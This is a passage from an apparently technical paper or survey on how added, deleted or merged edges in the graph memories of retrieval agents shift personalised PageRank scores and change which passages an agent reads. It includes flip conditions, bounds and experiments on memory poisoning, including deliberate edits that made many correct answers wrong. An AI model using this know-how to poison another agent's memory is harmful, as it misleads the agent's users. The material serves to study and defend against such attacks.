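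Strengthening an existing edge works the same way, except that t is already a neighbour of s, so it also loses part of what it received before. Its net gain is π(s)θ(1 − P_st), before multiplying by 1−α. If an edge already carries nine-tenths of the traffic out of a seed, strengthening it can add very little to t's score, however large the increase in weight.

### Adding an edge to the four-node example

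In the example from the first section, the seed s has edges to passage A and to an entity e, and e has an edge to passage B. All edges have weight 1, and α is 0.5. Adding an edge of weight 1 between s and B raises the strength of s from 2 to 3, so θ is 1/3.

| Node | Before | First term | First estimate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (seed) | 0.622 | +0.011 | 0.633 | 18/29 ≈ 0.621 |
| A (passage) | 0.156 | −0.052 | 0.104 | 3/29 ≈ 0.103 |
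| e (entity) | 0.178 | −0.063 | 0.115 | 4/29 ≈ 0.138 |
| B (passage) | 0.044 | +0.104 | 0.148 | 4/29 ≈ 0.138 |

B overtakes A. If k is 1, the agent now reads B instead of A, although the text of both passages is unchanged. In the first estimate, B's gain contributes twice as much to the reversal as A's loss. The seed had split its mass evenly between A and e, so half of what B gains from the seed comes from A and half from e.

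The first estimate is nearly right for A and about 0.010 too high for B. The new edge reduces the mass at e as well as at A, and e is B's other source of mass. One step later, B receives about 0.016 less from e and 0.002 more from s, which lowers the estimate to 0.134. Later terms raise it to the exact 0.138. The estimate for e is too low because B now has more mass and sends half of its outgoing mass to e.

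In real memories, the estimate is usually too low. On a graph built from 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Fei and colleagues found that the target's true gain was typically 4% above the estimate for edges of weight 1 and 20% above it for edges of weight 120. The first term leaves out walkers that step from the target back to a seed and then return along the new edge, and a heavier edge makes that round trip more likely. A target in a large graph probably gets little of its mass from the seeds' old neighbours, so the loss that affects B seldom matters there.

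### Why the starting point matters

Both capture and drain are proportional to π(s), the mass at the near end of the edge, and seeds often have far more mass than their surroundings. Suppose the new edge had the same weight but joined A to B instead of s to B. The exact scores would then be 1/6 for A and 1/12 for B. B's score nearly doubles, but A stays ahead and gains a little because B now sends some mass to A.

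A seed's strength also matters because it determines how large a share of the seed's outgoing mass a new edge can take. Fei and colleagues work through a HotpotQA question with five seeds. Four have strength 3 and a mass of about 0.001 each, and the fifth is a hub with strength 20 and a mass of 0.012. Adding an edge of weight 1 from each seed to the same passage sends that passage about 0.00079 in total. The hub holds three-quarters of the seeds' mass but supplies only about a third of this total, because the new edge takes 1/21 of the hub's outgoing mass, compared with 1/4 at each small seed.

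HippoRAG and its successor may make this worse by giving more restart weight to entities that few passages mention. These entities are better than common ones at identifying what a question is about, but they tend to have few edges. The hub in this question still has the most mass, perhaps because it receives mass from many passages.

The five seeds together hold only 0.016 of the mass. A node's score is at least α times its restart weight, so at α = 0.5 no more than about 3% of restarts can land on the seeds. The rest must land on passages, which supports the earlier suspicion that HippoRAG 2's small passage weights add up to most of the restart weight. The new edges therefore redirect only a small part of an already small mass, and whether that changes the top k depends on how close the competing passages' scores are.

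### Why extra weight soon stops helping

The first estimate depends on the weight W only through the share W/(W + str(s)), which cannot exceed 1. The table gives this share for seeds of different strengths.

| Strength of seed | W = 1 | W = 4 | W = 16 | W = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 57% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 | 5% | 17% | 44% | 86% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2% | 7% | 38% |

At a seed of strength 3, the first unit of weight on an added edge captures a quarter of the score the seed can pass on. Raising the weight from 16 to 120 adds only 14 percentage points. A hub saturates at a much higher edge weight, so limiting edge weight protects hubs better than seeds with few edges.

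The estimated capture, summed over the seeds, cannot exceed (1−α) Σ_s π(s). This ceiling depends only on the scores before the edit, so an operator can compute it for any question without adding an edge. For the HotpotQA question above, the ceiling is about 0.008, ten times what the edges of weight 1 capture, and much of the difference is at the hub.

In the four-node example, the exact scores approach 2/3 for s and 1/3 for B as the new edge grows heavier. The scores for A and e fall towards zero because walkers almost never move from s to either of them. But B already ranks first when the edge has weight 1, so a heavier edge changes the scores but not which passage the agent reads.

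### Losing a bridge

Deleting an edge of weight W reverses the effects of adding one. The far end v loses π(s)P_sv, which is all the score it received along the edge, and each remaining neighbour of s gains in proportion to the weight of its own edge. Unlike the gain from adding an edge, this loss has no W in the denominator to reduce it.

Deleting the edge between e and B in the original example leaves B, the two-hop passage, with no edges. B also has no restart weight, so no walker can reach it, its score falls to zero, and it drops out of consideration. The other scores become 2/3 for s and 1/6 each for A and e. Putting more weight on the edge between s and e would not make B reachable again. The result would be the same if the extraction program had never produced the edge between e and B.

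Deleting e–B lowers B's score much less if a second route leads to B. If the graph also has an edge from s to B, the deletion lowers B's score from 4/29 to 1/9, a loss of about a fifth. In HippoRAG 2, B would keep a small score even without any edges, because it has its own restart weight.

### What was already known about new links

Researchers studied these changes long before agents had graph memories, mostly because website owners wanted to rank higher on Google. Avrachenkov and Litvak (2006), in *The Effect of New Links on Google PageRank*, derived exact formulas for a page that adds links to others. Let Z_ij be the expected number of visits to page j by a walker who starts at i and stops at the first restart. If page i adds one link, to page t, and then has m links in all, the new score of any other page j is

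π′(j) = π(j) + π(i) · (1/m) · [(1−α)Z_tj − Z_ij] / D

where D = 1 − (1/m)[1 + (1−α)Z_ti − Z_ii]. The bracket in the numerator compares the visits j receives from walkers who take the new link with those it would have received from the old links. It is capture minus drain, followed to the end of each walk. D corrects for walkers who come back to page i and choose a link again. As in the first estimate, the change is proportional to the score of the page where the link starts.

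Adding a single link always raises the score of the page it points to. But Avrachenkov and Litvak point out that a page's score can fall despite gaining a link, if the same source adds several other links at once and most of them lead to unrelated parts of the web. Edges from one seed to different targets likewise weaken each other's effect.

A page can raise its own score by changing its outgoing links, but these links affect only how often a walker who has reached the page comes back before restarting. The page can therefore multiply its score by at most 1/(1−(1−α)²), where α is the probability of restarting at each step. This limit is about 3.6 at Google's original setting of α = 0.15 and only 4/3 at α = 0.5. Engström and Silvestrov (2018), in *PageRank for evolving link structures*, obtain the same factor for two pages that link only to each other, where a walker goes back and forth until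 the next restart.

A single page maximizes its PageRank by having just one link, to the page from which a random walker returns soonest. The linked page's own popularity doesn't matter. *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks* (De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren, 2007) extends this result to whole websites, provided every page has some path to the rest of the web. In the best arrangement, the pages form a chain, each page links back to all earlier ones, and only the last page has a link out of the site. Removing an internal link can raise or lower the site's total score. In one of the paper's examples, removing one internal link from a three-page site raised the total from 0.199 to 0.22, while removing a different one lowered it to 0.179.

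*Robustness of large-scale stochastic matrices to localized perturbations* (Como and Fagnani, 2013) bounds the overall change in the scores when edits, which may be drastic, affect the outgoing links of only a small set of nodes, E. The scores barely change if E has very little mass and its share of the restart weight stays well below 1. The bound is uninformative if E contains the only seed, as it does in the four-node example.

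For PageRank, the identity gives a simpler bound without this restriction. The absolute entries of Δ sum to at most 2π(E)(1−α)/α, so the mass that moves from some nodes to others is at most π(E)(1−α)/α. This is close to a bound that Ng, Zheng and Jordan published in 2001. With α = 0.5, the mass that moves is at most what the edited nodes already held. In the example, s and B together held 0.667, and about 0.093 moved. In the HotpotQA question, edges of any weight between the five seeds and one passage could move at most the passage's own mass plus 1.6% of the total.

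A small total change in scores can still reorder the results. De Kerchove and colleagues cite a proof by Lempel and Moran that minor changes in links can alter a PageRank ranking dramatically. *Link Evolutions* (Chien, Dwork and colleagues, 2004) describes a fast algorithm for approximating the new scores as links change, which remained accurate after large changes.

### Two-way edges and other people's seeds

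Web links run one way, but the edges in these memories run both ways, so adding one edge amounts to adding two opposite links. If the new edge in the example ran only from s to B, B would score 10/71, or about 0.141, and s would drop to 0.592. The link back from B returns some of B's mass to s, so B scores 0.138 and s scores 0.621.

The seed s scored 0.622 before the edit, so gaining an edge lowered its score slightly. Of the walkers that take two steps from s without restarting, two-thirds now end up back at s, down from three-quarters. *Spectral Rank Monotonicity on Undirected Networks* (2022) proves that a new two-way edge can lower both the score and the rank of one of its ends. *Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* (2022) reports cases in real graphs and shows that knowing which end ranks higher is not enough to tell whether that end will benefit. According to *Semi-Monotonicity for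 Spectral Centrality Measures* (2026), at least one end always gains if either end had a score above zero. In HippoRAG 2, where passages have their own restart weight, a correct link could therefore lower the score of the passage it was meant to help.

A bigger difference between the web and graph memories is who may add an edge, and where. A web author controls only the links that leave their own pages, and so can redirect only the mass those pages already receive. To gain more, the author needs a link from someone else's page, and de Kerchove and colleagues remark that this usually means paying for it or offering a link in return. Fei and colleagues point out that graph memories lack this restriction. Any writer whose edges the memory accepts can attach one to a seed of another person's question and redirect mass that the writer's own records never received.

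At α = 0.5, a web page that rearranged its own links could raise its score by at most a third. In the example, B's score more than tripled, and a passage that starts with a score near zero can gain by a far larger factor, because the estimated capture doesn't depend on the passage's previous score. Writers who can submit only text don't need to own the seed, because a sentence that names it may be enough to give it a new edge.

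## When a change in scores changes the top results

The agent reads the k passages with the highest scores, so a change in scores matters only if it moves a passage across the cut-off between rank k and rank k+1. In the four-node example, a new edge between the seed s and passage B moved about 0.09 of the walk mass and changed which passage the agent read. Making the existing edge between s and passage A very heavy would move more mass, because A's score would rise from 0.156 towards 1/3. But A already ranks first, so the agent would read the same passage.

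### Stable scores and stable rankings

Ng, Zheng and Jordan's bound from 2001 limits the total change in the scores, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all nodes. If E is the set of nodes whose outgoing links changed, and π(E) is the mass they held before the edit, then

total change ≤ (2/α) π(E)

Editing a two-way edge changes the outgoing links of both nodes it connects, so both belong to E. The bound is useful for edits far from the seeds. If the edited nodes together held 0.0001 of the mass and α is 0.5, the scores can change by at most 0.0004 in total.

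The bound is much weaker near the seeds. When a question has only one seed, that seed holds at least α of the mass because every restart lands there, so the bound for any edit at the seed is at least 2. Two sets of scores that each sum to 1 can't differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound excludes no possible change. In the example, s and B held 0.667 of the mass, and the bound is 2.67.

Tighter limits are available, and the table compares them for the new edge between s and B.

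| Limit on the total change | Value |
|---|---|
| Ng, Zheng and Jordan: 2π(E)/α | 2.67 |
| The same with the factor 1−α: 2π(E)(1−α)/α | 1.33 |
| Largest change in one row, divided by 1−τ | 1.00 |
| Each edited node's mass multiplied by its θ | 0.46 |
| Actual total change | 0.19 |

The second limit follows from the exact identity in the previous section. The third is a general result about random walks, which *Nonlocal PageRank* (Cipolla, Durastante and Tudisco, 2020) applies to PageRank. It equals the largest total change in any one row of the transition matrix, including restarts, divided by 1−τ, where τ is half the largest total difference between two rows. This limit does not depend on how much mass the edited nodes hold, so it stays large even for an edit in a remote part of the graph. The fourth limit replaces π(E) with the sum of π(u)θ_u over the edited nodes, because only a share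 θ_u of the walkers leaving an edited node u take the new edge.

You could know the exact total change in scores and still not know whether the ranking changed. Cipolla and colleagues give an extreme case, a ring of 100 nodes on which ordinary PageRank gives every node the same score. When they add a single one-way edge from node 40 to node 1, the scores around those two nodes stand out from the rest. With α = 0.15, Ng, Zheng and Jordan's bound limits the total change to about 0.13, so most of the score stays where it was, but the new edge still creates an order among nodes that had been tied.

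Lempel and Moran call the missing property rank stability. Their proof that PageRank lacks it, mentioned in the previous section, is a worst-case result, so a typical edit may reorder very little. The proof also concerns the whole ranking, while a graph memory needs only the top k results to stay the same, so a swap between the passages at ranks 300 and 301 doesn't affect the agent.

### The boundary gap

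If an edit changes no score by more than ε, and the scores of the passages at ranks k and k+1 are more than 2ε apart, the same passages stay in the top k. At worst, a selected passage falls by ε and an unselected one rises by ε, which narrows the gap by 2ε, too little to close it. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, prove this for a similarity search that picks the starting points in a graph, but the proof works for any scores.

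The theorem assumes a fixed list of candidates. If an edit also adds a passage, the new passage has no earlier score to compare with and needs a separate check. Wang and Wu add that a stable selection may still be wrong, since an encoder with a systematic bias can give perfectly stable results. Similarly, a walk on a graph with a missing bridge may leave the needed passage so far below the cut-off that no small edit changes the results.

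PageRank gains and losses cancel, so no single score can change by more than half the total change, and the gap between two scores can shrink by at most the total. The top k results therefore cannot change if a limit on the total is smaller than the gap between ranks k and k+1. With α = 0.5 and the second limit in the table, this condition holds when the edited nodes' total PageRank score before the edit was less than half of that gap.

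That requirement is hard to meet near the seeds. For the HotpotQA question with five seeds from the previous section, the fifth-ranked passage scores 0.00076 more than a particular wrong passage. To rule out a swap between these two, the edited nodes must have held less than 0.00038. Each of the four small seeds holds about 0.001, so this kind of bound can't rule out a swap after an edit at any of them, though the swap may not happen.

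In the four-node example with k = 1, the scores of A and B differ by 0.111, so the theorem guarantees that the top result stays the same if no score changes by more than 0.056. A's score falls by 0.052, which is within that limit, but B's rises by 0.093, which exceeds it.

### The flip condition

Bounds on the total change cover the worst case for where the mass moves. If we know which edges someone added, we can estimate where the mass goes and compare that estimate directly with the gap. Fei and colleagues do this for edges of weight W that run from a question's seeds to a passage w outside the top k. The simplest form of their condition has four premises.

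1. The restart weights stay the same, so only the edges affect the scores.
2. The new score of w is about π(w) plus the first estimate of the capture.
3. The k-th passage keeps its old score, written m_k.
4. The passage w enters the top k if its new score is higher than the k-th passage's.

From these it follows that the selection flips when

π(w) + (1−α) Σ_s π(s) · W / (W + str(s)) > m_k

or, equivalently, when the capture exceeds the boundary gap, m_k − π(w). Everything in this condition except W comes from the graph before the edit.

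In the four-node example, the condition misses a flip. The new edge adds an estimated 0.104 to B's score, raising it from 0.044 to 0.148. That is still below passage A's score of 0.156, so the condition predicts no flip. But the exact scores after the edit are 0.138 for B and 0.103 for A, so the agent reads B.

The third premise fails. A gets all its mass from the seed, so it loses 0.052 to the drain. The second is also slightly wrong, but that error is much smaller and favours A.

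Fei and colleagues correct for this with a ratio, x, that includes the drain on the k-th passage:

x = capture / (boundary gap − drain)

They predict a flip when x reaches 1. In the example, the drain shrinks the gap from 0.111 to 0.059. Dividing the capture of 0.104 by 0.059 gives x = 1.75, which correctly predicts the flip. If the drain alone is larger than the gap, the ratio no longer makes sense, but w overtakes the k-th passage even without gaining anything.

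The score lost by the seeds' old neighbours matters most when the new edges end at an entity instead of a passage. The score that flows along those edges is then divided among all the passages attached to the entity, so each gains only a little, while the old neighbours lose as much as they would if the edges ended at a passage. A condition based only on the gains would miss many of these changes in the top results.

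A passage ranked above k can also be the one that drops out. Suppose the passage at rank 2 scores twice as much as the one at rank 5, but gets all its mass from a seed of strength 3. A new edge of weight 1 at that seed removes a quarter of the passage's score, which leaves it above the passage at rank 5. An edge of weight 4 removes 57% and puts it below. A passage directly attached to a seed may well be the gold passage, so an operator who checks only the k-th score could miss the most important loss. It is safer to subtract each selected passage's drain and then sort the passages again.

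The capture and the drain are both first-step estimates, so the true threshold is not exactly 1. On the large HotpotQA graph, real gains were typically 4% to 20% larger than estimated. If this were the only error, flips would begin at an x of about 0.96 for edges of weight 1 and 0.83 for edges of weight 120. In tests on HippoRAG 2 graphs, edits with x above 1 almost always caused a flip.

The same comparison works for a deletion. A passage v that loses its edge to a seed s loses about (1−α)π(s)P_sv of its score, and it drops out of the top results if this loss is larger than its lead over the best passage outside them. In the example, deleting the edge between s and A removes A's entire score of 0.156, which is more than its lead of 0.111. B then ranks first with 1/12, or about 0.083. B's score rises a little because walkers who would have gone to A now go towards e, but B would have ranked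 first without that gain.

### A flip with almost nothing to spare

The HotpotQA question shows how small the quantities can be in a real memory. With an edge of weight 1 from each of its four small seeds and its hub to the wrong passage, the capture is

½ · [4 · 0.001/4 + 0.012/21] ≈ 0.00079

The boundary gap is 0.00076, and Fei and colleagues calculate x as 1.03. This is about equal to the capture divided by the gap, so the drain on the fifth passage must have been negligible. When they ran the walk on the edited graph, the wrong passage did enter the top five, in fifth place.

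The capture exceeds the gap by only about 0.00003 of the total mass. Edges from only four of the seeds would probably have left the selection unchanged. Without the edge from one small seed, the capture falls to about 0.00066 and x to about 0.87. Without the edge from the hub, x falls to about 0.66. A few ordinary updates that widened the gap slightly would also have left the selection unchanged, so a prediction made today may not hold after the memory has grown.

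The gold passage stayed in first place throughout. A flip is a change in which passages the agent reads, and here the agent lost only the passage in fifth place. Whether a flip damages the answer depends on whether the model needed the lost passage and on what replaced it.

### Which questions can ever flip

However heavy the new edges are, the estimated capture stays below the ceiling from the previous section, (1−α) Σ_s π(s). For a chosen passage w, the questions that edges from the seeds can ever flip are therefore those for which

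m_k − π(w) < (1−α) Σ_s π(s)

Like the ceiling, this set depends only on the original graph, as Fei and colleagues point out, so an operator can list the exposed questions before anyone edits it. In the four-node example, the gap is 0.111 and the ceiling is 0.311, so the question belongs to the set. In the HotpotQA case, edges with enough weight could lift a wrong passage into the top five unless it started more than about 0.008 below the fifth passage.

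Many questions must belong to this set because of how the walk works. Suppose the k-th passage has no restart weight of its own and gets all its mass directly from the seeds. Its score is then at most (1−α) Σ_s π(s), which is the ceiling. If w has any mass, the gap is smaller than the passage's score, so w can overtake it if the edges are heavy enough. A question can be outside the set only if the k-th passage gets mass from somewhere else, such as other passages and entities or its own restart weight.

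HippoRAG 2 spreads much of its restart weight over the passages, which leaves less mass at the entity seeds for a new edge to redirect. This lowers the ceiling on score changes, but it does not necessarily protect the top results. Thousands of nodes share the remaining mass, so the gaps between competing passages can also become small. In the HotpotQA case, the five seeds held only 0.016 of the mass, which was still enough for a new edge to change the top results.

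The set is an estimate because the one-line condition leaves out the drain and the walkers that return to a seed and take the new edge again. It also covers only edges from the seeds to one passage. A merge, a deletion, or a group of edges to an entity could change the top results for a question outside the set, so an operator can't assume those questions are safe.

### The restart floor

A node's score is never less than α times its restart weight, because what its neighbours add cannot be negative:

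π(v) ≥ αr(v)

This minimum is the node's restart floor. The transition matrix does not appear in it, so changing the edges cannot lower it while r stays the same. For a walk with a single seed, the floor at that seed is α. Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) count this as a distortion in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, because for most nodes it is far higher than the score from a random walk without restarts. A memory designed to favour passages that match the question can use this floor.

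In the June 2026 version of their paper, Fei and colleagues argue that a high enough floor protects a passage from eviction. With α = 0.5, k = 5 and five seeds of equal weight, a seed passage has a restart weight of 0.2 and a floor of 0.10. They compare this floor with α(1−α)/k = 0.05, the least mass that a rival can capture once it takes over one seed's outgoing traffic. Since 0.10 is more than 0.05, they conclude that the passage cannot be evicted.

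However, 0.05 is the rival's minimum score, and proving safety requires its maximum. The rival can score higher by collecting mass from several seeds at once. The floor guarantees the passage a minimum score, but its rank also depends on how many other passages score higher.

In a small counterexample, an entity c has an edge of weight 1 to each of six passages. Five of the passages are seeds with a restart weight of 0.2 each, and the sixth, w, has none. At first the agent reads the five seeds. Then someone adds an edge of weight 1 between w and each of four of the five seeds.

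| Passage | Restart weight | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| Each of the four seeds with a new edge | 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| The fifth seed | 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

The fifth seed drops to sixth place and out of the prompt. Its restart weight and its only edge have not changed, and its score is still above the floor of 0.10. Its score fell slightly because c now receives less mass and passes less on, while the other four seeds' scores rose slightly because of walkers returning from w.

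### When a passage cannot drop out

A large enough floor does guarantee a place in the top k. The condition is

αr(v) > 1/(k+1)

To see why, suppose that v met this condition but dropped out of the top k. Then k other passages would each score at least as much as v, which still scores at least αr(v). The scores of v and those k passages would add up to more than (k+1) · 1/(k+1) = 1, which is impossible because all the scores sum to 1. The argument does not depend on the edges, so it holds however many of them change, as long as r does not.

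With k = 5 and α = 0.5, the passage needs more than a third of all the restart weight. We can relax this a little, because nodes outside the competition have floors too and keep some of the mass away from v's rivals. Let C be the k other passages with the most restart weight, and r(C) their combined weight. The nodes outside C and v keep at least α(1 − r(C) − r(v)), and repeating the argument with what remains gives the condition

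kαr(v) > 1 − α + αr(C)

With k = 5 and α = 0.5, this becomes r(v) > (1 + r(C))/5. If all the other seeds are entities, r(C) is zero and any restart weight above 0.2 is enough. At exactly 0.2, the worst outcome is a tie, so the June argument's conclusion is nearly right in that case. But its cut-off is 0.1, and a passage with a restart weight between 0.1 and 0.2 can still drop out, even when no other passage has any restart weight.

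HippoRAG 2 is far below these values. In the question about Erik Hort, the best-matching passage had a weight of 0.05, compared with about 3 for the three phrase seeds together. Its share of the restart weight was at most 0.016 and its floor was at most 0.008, while the simple condition requires a floor above 0.167. The guarantee is more relevant to a memory like AtomMem, where the walk restarts at stored facts. If one fact matched the question much better than the others, it could hold more than a third of the restart weight.

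A smaller floor can still keep a passage v ranked above another passage w. If αr(v) is larger than π(w) plus the ceiling on the capture, then, to a first estimate, edges from the seeds to w should not lift w above v. When scores near the cut-off differ by less than a thousandth, as they did in the HotpotQA case, even a floor of a few thousandths could determine which passage stays in the top results.

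All of this assumes that r stays the same, but in HippoRAG 2 a new passage changes r even if it names none of the seeds. Each added passage takes a small share of the restart weight, which lowers the floor of every existing passage. A guarantee calculated for one version of the memory therefore needs recalculating when new text is added, even if no existing edge has changed.

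## How to measure the sensitivity of a memory

The flip condition estimates from the original graph whether an edit will change the top k. Checking such an estimate, or comparing two memories, requires running the same questions on the original graph and on an edited copy. The conclusion depends on what is counted, which edits are tried, and how much the results vary without any edit.

### What to count

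The simplest measure is the share of queries whose top k results change after an edit. With k = 5, it treats losing one irrelevant passage in fifth place the same as losing all five, and it can count meaningless changes. Fei and colleagues tested Mem0, an agent memory that keeps extracted relations in a graph, and found that one added relation changed the top five on 85% of queries. Most of these changes were swaps between relations with equal BM25 scores.

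Measured sensitivity also depends on which questions are included. In a HotpotQA test of HippoRAG 2, 252 of 1,000 questions fell back to embedding search, where edges have no effect. Adding edges of weight 1 changed the top five results for 35.5% of the 732 questions tested, which is about 26% of all 1,000.

Jaccard overlap, which Lairgi and colleagues used to compare extraction runs, measures how much of the list changed. With k = 5, it is 0.67 after one replacement and 0.43 after two. *Consistent Identification of Top-$K$ Nodes in Noisy Networks* (2026) uses the average of this overlap to measure how well the set of most central nodes survives random errors in the edges. The average does not show how changes are distributed across questions. It is 0.90 both when 30% of questions have one passage replaced and when 10% have all five replaced.

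Jaccard overlap ignores order. Rank-biased overlap compares the first d results of both lists at every depth d and gives the deeper comparisons less weight:

RBO = (1−p) Σ_d p^(d−1) · (results shared in the first d) / d

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. For lists of five, we can rescale the sum so that identical lists score 1. With p = 0.9, replacing the fifth passage gives a score of 0.97 and replacing the first gives 0.50, while the Jaccard overlap is 0.67 either way. Rank-biased overlap also falls when the same five passages appear in a different order, although the model still reads all of them.

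Gold hit@k records only whether at least one gold passage is in the top k, so it can miss losses that recall@k shows. If a question needs two passages and loses one, the hit stays at 1 while recall drops to 0.5, and the agent may no longer be able to answer. Neither measure changes when a misleading passage replaces a harmless one. Both also need a benchmark's labels, so an operator can't compute them for live questions.

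Another option is to find the smallest number of edits that causes a flip. This number depends on which edits the test allows and the maximum weight it allows for new edges. A question that one edge can flip may still be safe in practice if no writer can add that edge.

The last measure is how often the answer changes when the selection changes. Fei and colleagues count a change as harmful if the answer was correct on the original graph and both an automatic text match and a judge model find that the new answer differs from the correct one. The June 2026 version of their paper separates the chance that the selection changes from the chance that the answer then becomes wrong. The second chance reached 62% on MuSiQue. Reporting both helps explain a low overall rate, which can mean either that the selection rarely changes or that the model can usually answer correctly without the lost passage.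 Only the second chance depends on the model that writes the answer. For ordinary updates, a fair test should also count wrong answers that become right.

### Relying on the graph and being moved by it

Researchers who switch off the graph walk and measure the drop in accuracy learn how much a memory relies on its graph, but not how much an editor can shift the results by changing a few edges.

The June version measures reliance on the graph as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between the top k results with the graph and the top k from a method without it. HippoRAG 2 scored 0.24. A Graphiti setting that orders facts by their distance from a chosen node scored 0.63, but added edges pushed out none of the needed facts in 28 attempts. In that setting, text search chooses the candidates and the graph only reorders them.

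The researchers acknowledge that the 0.63 partly reflects their choice of centre node, and zero out of 28 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Still, the example shows that a memory can rely heavily on the graph without small edits easily changing what it retrieves. Conversely, a memory whose average accuracy barely depends on the graph may have such small gaps at the cut-off that editing one edge changes what the agent reads.

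### Controls

A sound test needs edits for comparison. Adding the same number of edges, with the same weights, between random nodes gives a poor comparison. In a large graph, almost all of these edges will be far from the seeds, so nearly any deliberate edit will seem to have a large effect by comparison.

A stricter control shuffles the endpoints, keeping each new edge at its seed but sending it to a different node. If the shuffled edges cause as many losses as the originals, the losses come from the drain on the seeds' old neighbours, and the choice of target hardly matters. In the June version, edges chosen with knowledge of the correct answer made 14 of 156 answers wrong, while edges redirected away from the targets made one wrong. Another control uses ordinary, harmless additions. In one end-to-end test, deliberate additions made 72% of 67 correct answers wrong, while harmless ones made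 none wrong.

Predictions are more convincing if researchers record them before the experiment. Before adding any edges to the 1,000-question HotpotQA graph, Fei and colleagues recorded a hash of their predictions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. For edges of weight 16, they predicted flips on 79.4% of questions and measured 84.7%. The AUC was 0.993, so a question that flipped almost always had a higher predicted ratio x than one that didn't. A report should give both the AUC and the flip rates, because here the ranking was nearly perfect but the predicted rate was about five points too low.

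Questions about the same conversation share a graph, so their results are not independent. For conversation memories, Fei and colleagues resample whole conversations. They draw as many conversations as the dataset contains, with replacement, and recompute the rate from all the questions in the draw. They repeat this 2,000 times to get an interval. On ten LoCoMo conversations, the share of correct answers that went wrong after an edit ranged from 8% to 40%. Treating the roughly 585 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, but the spread between conversations implies about 3. The HotpotQA questions all share one graph, so resampling them cannot show how results would differ on another graph.

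Repeated runs without edits show how much the results vary on their own. The walk always gives the same scores for the same graph and seeds, but HippoRAG 2 uses a language model to filter triples, and another model writes the answer. The June version reports variation of about two percentage points between runs. One of its weaker edits, a link that merges two entities, made 1.9% of answers wrong, which is within that variation.

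When an edit changes nothing, it is worth checking that it reached the graph. In an early run of one experiment, Fei and colleagues put internal node identifiers in the added text instead of names, so the extraction program could not make the intended links. They found the mistake and repeated the test. Otherwise, the lack of change would have looked like evidence that the memory was robust.

### Trying every edit

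The four-node example is small enough to try every single-edge edit. It has six pairs of nodes, and each edit either deletes the edge between a pair or adds one of weight 1.

| Edit | Score of A | Score of B | Top passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.156 | 0.044 | A |
| Delete s–A | 0 | 0.083 | B |
| Delete s–e | 0.333 | 0 | A |
| Delete e–B | 0.167 | 0 | A |
| Add s–B | 0.103 | 0.138 | B |
| Add A–B | 0.167 | 0.083 | A |
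| Add A–e | 0.179 | 0.034 | A |

Of the six possible edits, only deleting s–A and adding s–B change the top passage, and both touch the seed. An edit picked at random would change the top passage a third of the time, while an editor who could choose the edit would always succeed. The HotpotQA graph has 104,480 nodes and about 5.5 billion pairs of nodes, so nobody can test every edit there.

Looking for edges between well-connected or high-scoring nodes is a shortcut that can miss the edge that matters. In the example, nodes s and e have the highest PageRank scores and the most edges, but deleting the edge s–e increases A's lead.

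Two studies tested such shortcuts on a different kind of retrieval, in which a neural network turns each graph node into an embedding and a program ranks nodes by similarity to the query. *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, by Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, compared several ways to choose which of a target node's edges to delete. The table shows the average number of places the target fell after one deletion.

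| Choice of edge | PubMed, GCA model | CoraFull, EPAGCL model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.6 | 0.8 |
| By the neighbour's degree | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| By the neighbour's PageRank | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| By a trained estimator | 37.8 | 5.9 |

The negative number means that random deletions improved the target's rank. Degree and PageRank carried some information, but on PubMed they missed most of the possible effect.

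*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* reports a similar gap. On the Cora citation graph, with one of the paper's two models, deletions chosen by degree or by PageRank each demoted 38% of targets, while those chosen by a trained estimator demoted 60%. The paper also argues that no monotonic function of the degrees of an edge's two endpoints can predict the change in rank for every edge. It extends this conclusion to PageRank by treating it as a local measure like degree, but this step is weak because PageRank depends on the whole graph.

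For a memory that ranks by the walk, the flip condition is a better shortcut than either number, but it gives only an estimate. Exact methods exist for some narrower problems.

### The fewest deletions that change the top result

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) explains recommendations in an online shop. The recommender runs personalised PageRank from one user over a graph of users, items, reviews and categories, and recommends the highest-scoring item that the user hasn't already bought, rated or reviewed. The explanation is the smallest set of the user's own actions whose removal would put another item first. A user with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible sets, so the method must avoid checking them one by one.

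It can do so because every deleted edge starts at the user's node, where the walk restarts. Any walk from the user to an item can be split at its last visit to the user. The part before the split is the same for every item, so it multiplies all their scores by the same factor and can't change their order. After the split, the walker leaves along one of the user's remaining edges and doesn't come back, so the rest of the route doesn't depend on the user's other edges.

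To compare the top item a with a rival b, the method works as follows.

1. Remove all the user's outgoing edges. From each former neighbour n, compute the scores of a and b for a walk that restarts at n. Call them π_n(a) and π_n(b).
2. Give each of the user's edges a contribution, P_un · [π_n(a) − π_n(b)], where P_un is the edge's original share of the walkers who leave the user.
3. Add up the contributions. A positive total means that a is ahead of b.
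4. Delete edges in order, largest contribution first, until the total is no longer positive.
5. Repeat for the other rivals and keep the smallest set of deletions.

Step 4 finds the smallest set for each rival because no other set of the same size lowers the total as much. Deleting edges also raises the shares of the remaining edges, but all by the same factor, so the sign of the total stays correct.

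The same arithmetic works for the seed in the four-node example. The edge from s to A contributes ½ · (½ − 0) = 0.25 to A's lead over B, and the edge from s to e contributes ½ · (0 − 1/7) ≈ −0.07. The total is positive, so A ranks above B. Deleting the edge from s to A leaves only the negative term, so B ranks above A, as in the table of edits.

In a test on Amazon data for 500 users, with rivals limited to the original top five, PRINCE needed 3.41 deletions on average. Deleting the edges that contributed most to the top item's score took 4.62, because an edge that supports the top item may support its rival even more. With rivals from the top 20, PRINCE needed only 1.80 deletions, so a minimum edit count means little without the list of permitted rivals.

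We can extend the method from the top item to the top k. The selection stays the same exactly when every selected passage outranks every unselected one. We therefore run the comparison for each pair of a selected and an unselected passage, and the smallest result is the fewest deletions that change the selection. For k = 5 and the 11,656 passages of the MuSiQue corpus, there are 58,255 such pairs. Forcing one particular passage out of the top k is harder, because at least k others must outrank it.

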